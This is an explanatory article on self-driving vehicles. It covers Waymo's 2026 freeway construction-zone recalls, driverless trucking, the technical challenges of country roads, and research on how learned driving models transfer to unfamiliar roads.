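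In January 2024 Waymo began sending cars without a human driver onto Phoenix freeways, with only employees as passengers. The company had already driven millions of freeway miles in cars and heavy trucks with a specialist on board, according to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). In November 2025, Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced public freeway rides for a growing number of customers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo later added Miami and Austin. The preparation included closed-course tests and simulations of rare events such as vehicle breakdowns at high speed, eWeek reports.

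Five months later, the cars began having trouble with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and later recalled all 3,871 of its driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

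The report gives two causes, which could occur together. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is a typical highway problem, since a car that tries to steer around every obstruction at speed may select a gap between cones as the safest path. Waymo's software update improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight and made the car slow down when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help.

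Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart on 29 July, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also dates the gradual return of rides to late July. The cars may have run on freeways without paying passengers between June and late July.

The repair did not work. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic in all lanes behind them. Potter reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban five days later. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts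 Waymo Freeway Operations* cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working.

Waymo said that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated". The lack of collisions is somewhat reassuring, but a car travelling through a work zone at speed can miss a worker by luck. The failure also recurred after a recall meant to fix it, so "largely isolated" is hard to accept. Waymo's safety page doesn't list freeway mileage separately, so outsiders can't calculate how often the cars entered closures per mile or whether the update reduced that rate.

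Of the 16 construction-zone entries that the recall report and the state describe, 15 happened on just three days. Cars with identical software are especially likely to repeat the same mistake, though human drivers can also follow one another into a badly marked closure. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, and for a driverless fleet that assumption can suddenly fail when a road crew sets out its cones in an unfamiliar way.

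California has set no date for lifting the ban. Waymo must first show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Its city service continues at more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua.

### Driverless trucks

Trucking companies have made the opposite choice and started with highways, largely for commercial reasons. A truck can run between the same few depots all day, so engineers can map and test one route thoroughly before adding another. Paxton notes that carriers also struggle to hire drivers for long, tiring trips. A truck that drives only the highway part of a trip is still useful if a human takes over the trailer at a depot near the exit, whereas a taxi passenger wants to be taken to the door.

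Highway driving is technically harder for a driverless truck than for a driverless car. Suppose a loaded truck brakes at 4 m/s² and a car at 6 m/s². From 65 mph, with a half-second reaction time for both, the car stops in 85 m and the truck in 120 m, so the truck has to detect the same object 35 m further away. A fully loaded US truck weighs about 36 tonnes and has about 18 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at the same speed. It also cannot swerve as sharply, because the trailer may tip over or swing out of line.

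Stopping is also more awkward for a truck, which takes up more of the shoulder. US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles within ten minutes, and a truck with no driver cannot do this. City taxis face harder traffic, but their mistakes usually happen at speeds where braking can prevent a crash or make it less severe. Waymo worked on both until 2023, when it set aside its truck programme to concentrate on taxis. Paxton describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups.

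Aurora has gone furthest on US highways. It began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, and launched its second generation of trucks in July 2026 with hardware designed to last a million miles, according to Lockridge. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that the new equipment should cut hardware costs by more than half. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026. The carrier Hirschbach intends to add 500 to its fleet in 2027 and 2028 under a preliminary agreement. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the engineering company Roush aims to be building Aurora's trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

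The record behind these plans is still short. By June, Aurora had covered 440,000 miles, about what four or five long-haul truckers drive in a year. At the average US rate, vehicles covering that distance would have had less than a 1 percent chance of a police-reported debris crash. The company took in $2 million and lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026. Its service does show that a truck can run a chosen highway route without a driver, which no supervised demonstration could establish.

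Other companies are close behind. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak, another US developer, said in September that its safety case for long-haul driving was 93 percent complete and that the company would start by the end of the year. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The percentage is Kodiak's own measure, and the last 7 percent could include the hardest items.

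Kodiak began running trucks with empty cabs around the start of 2025, on private dirt roads in the oilfields of West Texas, before it took on smooth, well-marked highways. The dirt roads are rough and unmarked, but the trucks drive slowly and meet little traffic, so they can stop when the right move is unclear.

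## What a country road demands

Like Kodiak's trucks on their dirt roads, a self-driving car on a public country road may have no painted lane to follow. It may also have few fixed objects to judge its position by and no room to pass an oncoming car. Light traffic makes some of the driving easier than in a city, but a country road lacks much of what makes a highway orderly.

### Finding the lane

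Supervised systems on sale today mostly steer by camera. The camera measures the car's distance from the painted lines, and the software adjusts the steering to keep that distance steady. Rajamani and colleagues note that quiet country roads often have no line along the right-hand edge and sometimes none down the centre. Ort, Paull and Rus (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Rural Environments without Detailed Prior Maps*, write that 65 percent of US roads lack reliable lane markings and more than a third are unpaved. Both figures are shares of the road network, not of traffic, and the busiest roads are the most likely to be marked.

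Existing lines can also be hard to see. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems in production cars, lists faded markings, uneven surfaces and a shortage of reflective materials as common problems on rural roads. Reflective paint matters most on roads lit only by headlights.

In Minnesota, a thin layer of frost over the lines can prevent a driver from switching on automatic steering. After a snowfall, passing tyres clear the wheel tracks first, so the lines stay covered longer than the rest of the lane. A human driver can follow the tracks, but a system that looks only for lines cannot. Other software could, since the program that steered Navlab 5 in 1995 used ruts as well as painted lines.

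Where a road has no painted lines, a car can follow the road's edge if it can detect it. City streets usually have kerbs, but a gravel lane may fade gradually into its verge. The laser-scanner recordings in *Panoptic-CUDAL* (2025), from one rainy day in a small Australian country town, include puddles, roads without clear boundaries and open areas with few objects for reference, all of which make it harder for software to separate the road from its surroundings. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) warns that systems designed for well-paved cities "will likely face problems" on unpaved roads, which are common in Brazil. This expectation is reasonable, but it is not a measured failure rate.

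Vegetation is also a problem, because a laser scanner gets an echo from a stalk of grass leaning over the road much as it does from a post. A car that avoids both will brake or drift towards the middle of the road unnecessarily, while ignoring both risks hitting the post.

### Driving with a simple map

Many driverless cars carry a detailed map of every lane, kerb and stop sign in their area. They compare it with their sensor readings to work out where they are and what lies beyond the next bend. MIT News' *Self-driving cars for country roads* explains that companies have little incentive to make such maps for roads with little traffic. Based on the US averages given earlier, a mapped mile of highway would serve about 260 times as many vehicles a day as a mapped mile of rural local road.

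Detailed maps also take up more storage space. Ort and colleagues cite one that needed 200 gigabytes for 20,000 miles of road, compared with 3.5 gigabytes for a simple map of the same area. At that rate, 4 million miles of US road would need 40 terabytes. A large company can easily store that much, so the greater obstacle is probably the cost of surveying the roads and resurveying them as they change.

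The MIT team's alternative, MapLite, uses OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The map shows how roads connect but not exactly where their edges are, so the car finds the edges with its own sensors. GPS gives the car's rough position, and route-planning software chooses which roads to take.

A spinning laser traces rings of points on the ground around the car. Where a ring crosses the road, the measured distance changes smoothly from one point to the next, but on grass or among trees it jumps. The software searches outwards from the road until the jumps become unusually large and marks an edge there. It fits a curve to the edge points on each side and steers along the average of the two curves. It also blends each new path with the previous one, adjusted for the car's movement, so one bad scan doesn't steer the car off course.

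The team checked 700 scans from about a kilometre of narrow, unmarked road at a test site in Devens, Massachusetts:

| | Without blending | With blending |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of path from road centre | 0.75 m | 0.90 m |
| Paths that stayed within the road edges | 97.6% | 99.3% |
| Average overshoot of the paths that did not | 1.39 m | 0.10 m |

Blending slightly increased the typical error but nearly eliminated dangerous errors. A Toyota Prius then drove the kilometre with no human intervention. Most of the paths that left the road went off it far ahead of the car, so the car had time to correct them.

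These results are less reassuring for a road with traffic. A path counted as inside the road if it stayed within 3 m of the centre, but a car 1.8 m wide has wheels over the edge once its path is more than 2.1 m from the centre. The site had no oncoming vehicles, so the Prius drove down the middle. If it had kept to one half of a 6 m road, it would have had 0.6 m to spare on each side, less than the average error.

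The system could detect the road up to 35 m ahead. Ort and colleagues argue that this would allow speeds well above 30 m/s (67 mph), although the Prius never exceeded 10 m/s. Such speeds would be unsafe with so short a view, because a car doing 30 m/s needs 105 m to stop, assuming a half-second reaction and braking at 5 m/s². Under the same assumptions, the fastest speed from which it could stop within 35 m is about 59 km/h (37 mph). According to MIT News, MapLite was also not yet reliable on mountain roads because it did not account for large changes in height.

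### Knowing the position

Rajamani and colleagues tried another way to steer without lane markings, using satellite positioning accurate enough to keep a car in its lane. Fixed receivers at known locations measure the error in the satellite signals and send corrections to the car, a technique called real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning. The team drove a minivan equipped with the system on several kinds of road in and around Minneapolis.

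| Road | Satellites in use | Time without accurate corrections | Estimated position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural main road, open sky | 20 or more | Almost none | Under 10 cm |
| Suburban road with trees | Fewer | About 20% | Sometimes over 1 m |
| Downtown Minneapolis | Sometimes under 4 | About 40% | Often over 1 m |

This method worked best in open country, because tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals. The errors are standard deviations predicted by the equipment, not differences from an independent measurement. The team tested only two rural roads and wrote that more were needed. Its figures for tree cover come from the suburbs, so they only suggest what would happen in a forest.

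Under trees, the signal sometimes disappeared for several seconds. To see how a car might do without it, the researchers switched off the satellite receiver and tracked the minivan with its laser scanner and motion sensors. Its estimated position drifted by about 0.2 m after one second, 0.5 m after five and 0.8 m after ten. If all the drift were sideways, a car with 0.6 m to spare would leave its lane between five and ten seconds after losing the signal. At 80 km/h it covers 111 m in five seconds, so it might get past a short line of trees but not through a long wood. The researchers concluded that reliable laser positioning needs a map made in advance, which brings back the mapping work that MapLite avoids.

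Their satellite receiver, which used a second antenna to measure which way the minivan was pointing, was expensive too, at more than $17,500 in about 2022. The team found a cheaper method using radar, which measures how fast the minivan is approaching fixed objects such as trees. That speed depends on the object's direction, so two objects are enough to calculate how fast the minivan is moving forwards and sideways. Taking the median over many pairs of objects helped to measure the minivan's direction to within about one degree.

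Knowing a car's exact position is of little use without an accurate map of the road. OpenStreetMap coordinates can be so inaccurate that following them exactly would be dangerous. *LIDAR data based Segmentation and Localization using Open Street Maps* (Ninan and Rathinam, 2022) reports an average error of 6.5 m when locating a vehicle by matching laser scans of rural roads to OpenStreetMap. That is usually accurate enough to identify which road a car is on, but not which side of the road.

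Cars can also locate themselves by landmarks. For *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) drove nine routes repeatedly. They used the first trip on each route as a map and matched laser scans from later trips to it. They had tuned their software almost entirely for suburban and industrial streets. They counted a trip as a success if the average error was below 3 m both along the road and sideways.

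| Route | Error along the road | Sideways error | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 0.04 m | 0.02 m | 9 of 9 |
| Farmland | 0.41 m | 0.04 m | 9 of 9 |
| Forest | 0.37 m | 0.25 m | 1 of 3 |
| Freeway | 0.05 m | 0.03 m | 1 of 1 |
| Elevated highway | – | – | 0 of 4 |
| Tunnel | – | – | 0 of 8 |

On the farm route, flat fields gave the software little to measure its progress by, so its error along the road was 11 times as large as in the suburbs. The sideways error, which matters more for staying in lane, was still tiny. In the forest, the reference positions could be off by 0.4 m, so the two failed trips are better evidence that the route was difficult than the errors measured on the successful trip.

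The worst results came from the tunnel and the elevated highway, where the long walls look the same at every point. A shortage of landmarks is therefore a problem outside rural areas too.

### Seeing hazards

The main difficulty on a highway is recognising a small object far ahead, whereas on a country road a bend, crest or hedge may hide even a large object until the car is close. Rule 154 of Britain's Highway Code, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, tells drivers to expect horse riders, cyclists, slow farm vehicles and mud, and to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear.

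That rule does not help with an animal that runs into the clear stretch from the side. If a deer steps through a hedge 30 m ahead of a car doing 80 km/h, then with a half-second reaction and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car hits the deer at about 59 km/h. From 50 km/h it would stop in 23 m. Better sensors cannot see through the hedge, so the car needs to slow down before there is anything to detect. Slowing beside every hedge would make the car uselessly slow, so the system needs to estimate where animals are likely to be. Livestock cause a different problem, because a flock can fill the road and stay there. The car may have to wait, or creep forward when a farmer waves it on.

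Potholes are harder to detect than debris of the same size. From a distance, the near edge of the hole hides the bottom, and a laser beam at a shallow angle can pass straight over the hole. A fallen branch sticks up, but may have enough leaves to look like the vegetation the car has learned to brush past.

Floodwater hides the road surface. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, The Washington Times (2026) reports. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on higher-speed roads the cars might "slow but not stop" for water they could not cross. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, according to TTNews (2026), restricted their access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. A camera shows the surface of the water but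 not its depth, so a car may need to stop for a puddle it could have crossed.

Dust on dry gravel roads affects cameras and laser scanners. Lisus and colleagues followed another vehicle on half their farm trips so that its dust would obscure the view. The laser method still located their car on every trip, but locating a car requires seeing only part of the scene. A dust cloud that leaves enough fields and fences visible to locate the car could still hide an oncoming tractor.

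### Crossing and overtaking

At a rural junction without signals, a car on the side road has to find a gap in fast traffic. If it must travel 14 m to clear a two-lane road and accelerates at 2 m/s², crossing takes about 4.5 seconds, including a short delay before it moves. With a two-second margin, any vehicle approaching at 60 mph must be at least 174 m away. The sensors therefore need a long range to the left and right as well as ahead. On the car that Lisus and colleagues used, the longest-range laser scanner reaches 500 m but covers only a 120-degree arc, while the all-round scanner reaches 245 m.

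Traffic on US rural roads off the highways is light, averaging about one vehicle every two minutes, so a cautious car at a junction can usually wait for a long gap. Waiting doesn't help if a hedge blocks the view. Germany's road code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), allows drivers to edge carefully into a blind junction until they can see. Sensors near the front bumper would help, because they could detect traffic beyond the hedge before most of the car was in the road.

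Overtaking requires seeing farther ahead. A car travelling at 80 km/h behind a tractor at 40 km/h gains 11 m on it every second. If the car must gain 60 m, including the lengths of both vehicles and the gaps between them, it will spend 5.4 seconds on the wrong side of the road and travel 120 m. An oncoming car at 100 km/h covers 150 m in that time, so the road must be clear for at least 270 m, which is beyond the all-round scanner's range. The German code allows overtaking only if the driver can see that it will not obstruct oncoming traffic at any point. It also requires motor vehicles to leave at least 2 m when passing a cyclist or pedestrian outside a town, which is impossible on a single-track lane unless someone pulls off the road.

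A self-driving car can stay behind the tractor. Over 5 km this adds less than four minutes to the trip, although impatient drivers may queue behind the car and start overtaking both vehicles. Researchers have also designed systems that overtake. *Autonomous Vehicles in Rural Areas* (2025), a review from North Dakota State University, describes one by Vigne and colleagues that performed well in simulation. It divides the manoeuvre into stages and lets passengers choose a relaxed or sporty style. The review also notes that most traffic simulators represent cities or freeways and relatively few represent two-lane roads with oncoming traffic, so developers have fewer ready-made tools for testing overtaking.

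### Meeting on a single-track lane

Suppose two cars approach each other around a bend on a lane wide enough for only one, and the hedges limit the view to 40 m. When they first see each other, they have 40 m between them, so each must stop within 20 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping-distance formula gives:

0.5v + v² ÷ 10 = 20, so v ≈ 11.9 m/s

Neither car can safely exceed about 43 km/h (27 mph), whatever the posted limit, which in Britain is often 60 mph. A driver who planned to stop within the full 40 m could go at 64 km/h, which would be safe if the only obstacle were a fallen tree. But if both drivers did this, they would collide while each was still doing 51 km/h.

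The German code legally requires drivers to be able to stop within half the distance they can see where a road is so narrow that they could endanger oncoming vehicles. Rule 154 of the Highway Code has no half-distance requirement, so a car programmed to follow its wording literally could take this bend too fast.

Even 43 km/h depends on good conditions. If mud or gravel reduces braking to 3 m/s², the limit falls to 34 km/h. The other driver may also react more slowly than a computer. A person doing 43 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 32 m to stop. That leaves the self-driving car 8 m to stop in, which limits it to about 25 km/h. The car therefore has to estimate, before anyone comes into view, how fast people drive on that lane.

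These calculations also allow the cars to stop with their bumpers almost touching. In a ruling summarised in JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1974/6/20 13Os55/74* (1974), Austria's Supreme Court held that drivers must not stop so late and so close together that one car's continued approach unsettles the other driver. By this standard, a computer that braked precisely at the last moment would still be driving badly.

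Once both cars have stopped, one of them has to reverse. Under Austrian law (JUSLINE, *§ 10 StVO 1960*), the vehicle that can reverse more easily, given its type and the surroundings, must do so. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should give way to traffic coming uphill whenever they can and, if necessary, reverse to a passing place. Neither rule settles every case. For example, the car going uphill might have a passing place directly behind it, while the one going downhill is towing a trailer and has two vehicles behind it.

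Suppose the self-driving car has an empty passing place 60 m behind it and the other car is towing a trailer. The self-driving car should reverse, but first it has to recognise the trailer, remember the passing place and check that nobody has come up behind. Reversing that far at a walking pace of 5 km/h takes about 43 seconds. The car has to back around the bend without putting a wheel in the ditch, then leave the other driver enough room to pass. In Britain, it would pull into a passing place on its left, or wait opposite one on its right so that the other car could pull in.

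The system also has to infer what the other driver intends. A flash of the headlights could mean "come through" or "I am coming through". A driver who stays still might be giving way, looking for reverse gear or waiting for the self-driving car to move. If the other car starts to roll backwards, the self-driving car should stop reversing, or both will back away and then meet again. The German code allows drivers to rely on someone giving up priority only after the two have reached an understanding. People usually do this with a nod or a wave, which a car with no driver cannot return.

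Zhang, Guang and colleagues (2024), in *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles*, designed a planner for part of this problem. It assumes that vehicles in each direction keep as close as possible to their own side of the road. Where the two strips they would occupy do not overlap, the vehicles have room to pass, and the planner marks a "meeting gap". It chooses a gap based on the vehicles' positions and speeds. It then works out several ways to enter the gap, such as driving in forwards or backing in, and selects the one that best balances safety and speed.

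The planner is meant to avoid the "freezing robot problem", in which a machine classes every path as unsafe and stops or shuffles back and forth. It suits a street narrowed by parked cars better than a lane between hedges, because it assumes straight road edges and must detect oncoming vehicles before planning around them. On a blind bend, the car might already have passed the best gap when the other vehicle appeared.

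### When the car cannot continue

A single-track lane has no kerbside or shoulder where a car in difficulty can stop. The German code prohibits stopping on narrow or blind stretches and in sharp bends, and under Rule 156 of the Highway Code, drivers should not park in passing places.

A stopped car is less likely to cause a crash on a country road than on a highway because there is so little traffic, but it may block the only road to a farm or village. According to *Autonomous Vehicles in Rural Areas*, emergency crews already take more than twice as long to respond in rural areas as in urban ones.

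Remote staff can advise a stuck car only if it has a data connection, and the review lists gaps in digital coverage among the main obstacles to rural service. RTK corrections can also reach a car over the internet, so a car in a dead spot could lose both its accurate position and its remote help. The receiver in the Minnesota minivan can take corrections from a satellite instead, but trees may block that signal too.

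An operator can reduce the problem by surveying mobile coverage and excluding roads without it from the operational design domain. A service in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, kept to 17 square miles and 75 pick-up and drop-off points, an area small enough to check thoroughly. An operator could also let a car enter a narrow stretch only if it can reverse out without help. Both measures would make the service safer, but they would rule out some of the remote roads where residents have the fewest other ways to travel.

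### What is rare, and where

Some of these situations are rare everywhere, while others are rare only on highways. The table gives rough judgements, not counts.

| Situation | Highway | Country road |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle in the car's path | Very rare | Routine on single-track lanes |
| Missing lane markings | Rare outside roadworks | Routine |
| Farm machinery or horse riders | Very rare | Routine in farming areas |
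| Vehicle cutting in from the next lane | Routine | Rare |
| Deep floodwater | Rare | Rare, except on some low-lying roads |
| Fallen tree across the road | Rare | Rare |

Other parts of country driving are easier than city driving. The car meets fewer pedestrians, parked cars and complicated signals, and it often has time to wait. But where there is no pavement, the few people on foot walk in the road, sometimes just beyond a bend.

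A developer can collect evidence about the routine situations with fairly little driving. US rural local roads carry roughly 180 vehicles a day on average. If a lane's traffic were spread evenly over 24 hours and every vehicle, including the test car, travelled at 30 mph, the 90 vehicles coming the other way would be about eight miles apart. A test car driving toward them would meet one every four miles, or about 3,000 in 12,000 miles. If it handled every meeting correctly, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 1,000 meetings on similar lanes. A million highway miles would include almost no such meetings.

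Those 12,000 miles would provide very little evidence of how a self-driving car handles deep floodwater or a fallen tree, so developers would still have to stage those hazards on a test track or in a simulator.

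## Whether learned driving skill carries over to new roads

Most self-driving software now learns at least part of its driving from recorded examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output, such as a path to steer along, closely matches the examples. A network can match them well and still fail on a road unlike any it trained on. Engineers call a difference between the conditions a system meets in use and those in its training or tests "distribution shift". Turning off a highway onto a country lane changes how often familiar situations come up and introduces some that never occur on highways.

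### Reweighting a highway record

Suppose a supervised system needs its driver to take over once every 1,000 miles where lane markings are clear and once every 20 miles where they are missing. On a highway where 1 percent of miles lack markings, the takeover rate is (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.00149 per mile, or about one every 670 miles. On a country road where 60 percent of miles lack markings, it is (0.40 × 0.001) + (0.60 × 0.05) = 0.0304 per mile, or about one every 33 miles. The rate is higher on the country road because unmarked miles are 60 times as common there, not because the system handles either kind of mile worse.

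An engineer can predict this change from the highway record alone by giving each recorded situation a weight:

weight = how often it occurs on the new road ÷ how often it occurs in the record

A mile without markings gets a weight of 60, and a mile with them gets about 0.4. This is the same arithmetic as standardising a crash rate, with situations in place of road types. The prediction can be imprecise because it depends heavily on a small part of the record. In 10,000 highway miles, only 100 would lack markings, and the driver would take over about five times on them. With so few takeovers, chance alone could put the predicted distance between takeovers anywhere from about 14 to 100 miles.

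The method fails completely when a car meets an oncoming one on a single-track lane. A highway record contains no such meetings, so the formula divides by zero. Reweighting the training examples fails for the same reason. A network can practise on unmarked miles 60 times as often, but the record contains no examples of reversing to a passing place.

Reweighting also assumes that the system handles a situation equally well wherever it occurs. Missing markings are probably easier to cope with on a wide, straight motorway than on a bend between hedges. The correct action can also change with location. A car on an unmarked road should keep left in Britain but right in France, even if the two roads look the same.

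### What a theorem can guarantee

In 2010, the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a theorem that limits how badly a learned model can do in a new setting. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the road ahead is clear. In words:

error on new roads ≤ error on old roads + difference between the roads + error of the best single model for both

In symbols:

εₙ(h) ≤ εₒ(h) + ½d + λ

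Here h is the model, and εₒ and εₙ are the shares of decisions it gets wrong on the old and new roads. The term ½d is the largest gap, over all pairs of models of the same type as h, between how often the two models disagree on the old roads and how often they disagree on the new ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new roads that any one model of that type could achieve.

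The proof compares h with h*, the best single model for both kinds of road. On the new roads, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than on the old roads, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The error of h on the new roads is therefore at most its error on the old roads, plus ½d, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on both kinds of road.

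Suppose a model gets 1 percent of its highway decisions wrong, ½d is 28 percent and λ is 3 percent. Its error on country roads is then at most 32 percent, the sum of the three, but it could be only 2 percent. A large difference between the roads therefore means that a good highway result can't rule out failure, though it doesn't predict failure.

The difference term, ½d, is at least the share of situations on the new roads that never occur on the old ones, because two flexible models can give the same outputs in every old-road situation and different outputs in all the others. If a tenth of the situations on country lanes never occur on highways, ½d is at least 10 percent, and better highway driving does not reduce it.

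Engineers can estimate the guarantee's difference term from unlabelled recordings, but they need correct answers from the new roads to measure λ. Without those, they have to assume λ is small. That assumption fails if the same view requires opposite actions in two countries, unless the model also receives something like a GPS position. For large neural networks, the difference term is often so big that the guarantee is useless.

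The theorem also gives every wrong decision equal weight and assumes that one decision does not affect the next. But a car that drifts towards the verge sees a view that careful drivers rarely record. This makes its next decision harder, so a small mistake can lead to a larger one.

### Rural roads in public datasets

Training on country roads would reduce the difference, but there are few public recordings of them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that the dominant datasets come mainly from a handful of US and European cities and Singapore. They include nuScenes and nuPlan, which researchers use to train and compare driving models. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) covers 78 datasets, five of which are described as including rural roads. That survey is about urban scenes, so it probably missed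 some rural datasets.

Existing rural recordings are small. The Boreas Road Trip dataset, recorded in Canada by Lisus and colleagues, has about 174 km of rural driving out of 643 km, but the car repeatedly drove the same two loops, which total only 27 km. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) uses about 85 km of driving in one county. In *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the largest dataset for off-road driving. Its 57,808 frames, 14 percent of them labelled rural, come from 145 stretches of about 100 m each, or about 14.5 km in all.

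The shortage of public recordings of rural driving makes it hard for independent researchers to check how well any system handles rural roads. It doesn't show that commercial systems lack rural training, because companies have far more recordings than are public, and outsiders don't know how much of that driving is rural.

### Suburban settings on farm roads

Besides the laser map matching described earlier, Lisus and colleagues tested radar and motion tracking, which estimates how far the car has moved from one scan to the next. They again used settings tuned mainly for the suburbs. The table shows how many trips each method completed successfully. Map matching had the same 3 m limit as before, and motion tracking was allowed to drift by less than 3 percent of the distance travelled.

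| Method | Built-up routes | Rural routes | Highway routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching radar scans to a map | 13 of 13 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 17 |
| Matching laser scans to a map | 13 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 17 |
| Tracking motion by radar | 22 of 22 | 14 of 14 | 17 of 24 |
| Tracking motion by laser | 22 of 22 | 14 of 14 | 22 of 24 |
| Tracking motion by radar, with software developed partly on these routes | 22 of 22 | 14 of 14 | 24 of 24 |

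Motion tracking never failed on the rural routes, but map matching did, though it had never failed in built-up areas. Radar failed on four of nine farm trips but on none in the forest, while the laser failed on two of three forest trips but on none at the farm. A car with both sensors could in principle have located itself on every rural trip, if it could detect which sensor was working.

Software tuned in the suburbs carried over better to the rural than to the highway routes, where the tunnel and the elevated road again caused most of the failures.

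The last row of the table suggests that using more varied data during development could help. The method in that row never failed, and Lisus and colleagues think this is because its developers had used early recordings from the same routes. But the method also measures speed directly from the radar signal, which helps where landmarks are scarce, so the development data may not be the only reason.

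Even a familiar road can change after it is mapped. On the suburban route, the error in the car's estimated height rose from 0.03 m to 0.19 m after a snowstorm when the software used a map made on a clear day. The error fell to 0.06 m when the software used a map made with the snowbanks present. Most of the error therefore came from the mismatch between the map and the road rather than from the snow itself.

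These programs mostly match shapes by fixed geometric rules. The 12 rural trips, on two routes, are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but they show that a program can get a perfect result on one kind of road and still fail on another.

### Detecting objects in a Chinese county

Recognising objects depends much more on learning. Zhu and colleagues fixed a smartphone to a dashboard, drove around Weishi County in Henan province in February 2026, and labelled 14 kinds of object in 4,720 images. The main international datasets rarely include some of these objects, such as electric tricycles, the small low-speed cars that many older villagers drive, and market stalls that spill into the road.

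They trained 13 detection programs on 4,200 real images, then repeated the training twice, adding 2,100 computer-generated village scenes the first time and 4,200 the second. They tested every version on 517 real images and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its box and the labelled box share at least half of their combined area.

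The best program scored 0.758 with the smaller set of synthetic images and 0.733 without them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data helps, but their table only weakly supports this. A different program scored 0.747 with real images alone, so the best overall score rose by only 0.011. Seven of the 13 programs did worse with the smaller synthetic set, and 12 did worse with the larger one. Synthetic images can supply situations that recordings lack, but they also introduce a distribution shift because they don't look quite like photographs.

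Scores for individual objects are more encouraging. The best program scored 0.947 on cars and 0.879 on electric tricycles, so objects missing from most datasets aren't necessarily hard to learn once a developer has local examples. It scored only 0.560 on stalls, which come in many shapes and are often half hidden by customers, and 0.470 on railings, which can mark the edge of the road.

All 13 programs trained on images from the county, so the study can't show how much worse a city-trained program would have done there. The test images also appear to come from the same 85 km of driving as the training images, and scores in another county could be lower.

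### Trained in one place, tested in another

To measure transfer, researchers need to train a model in one place and test it in another. Many common tests don't separate the two locations. *CityGen* (2026) points out that researchers who use the nuScenes dataset normally train and test their models on both of its cities, Boston and Singapore.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports tests of SparseDrive, a model trained only in Boston, in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Path error is the distance between the model's planned path and the one a human driver took. The adapted version was adjusted to the new images during the test.

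| Test area | Path error | Path error, adapted | Planned collisions | Planned collisions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The error in the planned paths roughly doubled, and collisions along those paths rose at least several-fold. Adaptation recovered 10 to 36 percent of the lost path accuracy. The model planned paths for recorded scenes and never steered a car, so the test can't show whether it would have corrected its mistakes while driving.

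Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model in a simulator for *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. The model had learned by imitating human drivers in Boston, and it reached its goal in only 42 percent of nine-second scenarios on simulated Singapore roads. Copies of the model then practised together on maps of Singapore. Each copy gained a point for reaching its goal and lost three quarters of a point for a collision or for leaving the road. It was also penalised if its driving differed too much from the human style learned in Boston. The success rate rose above 90 percent without any recordings of Singapore drivers.

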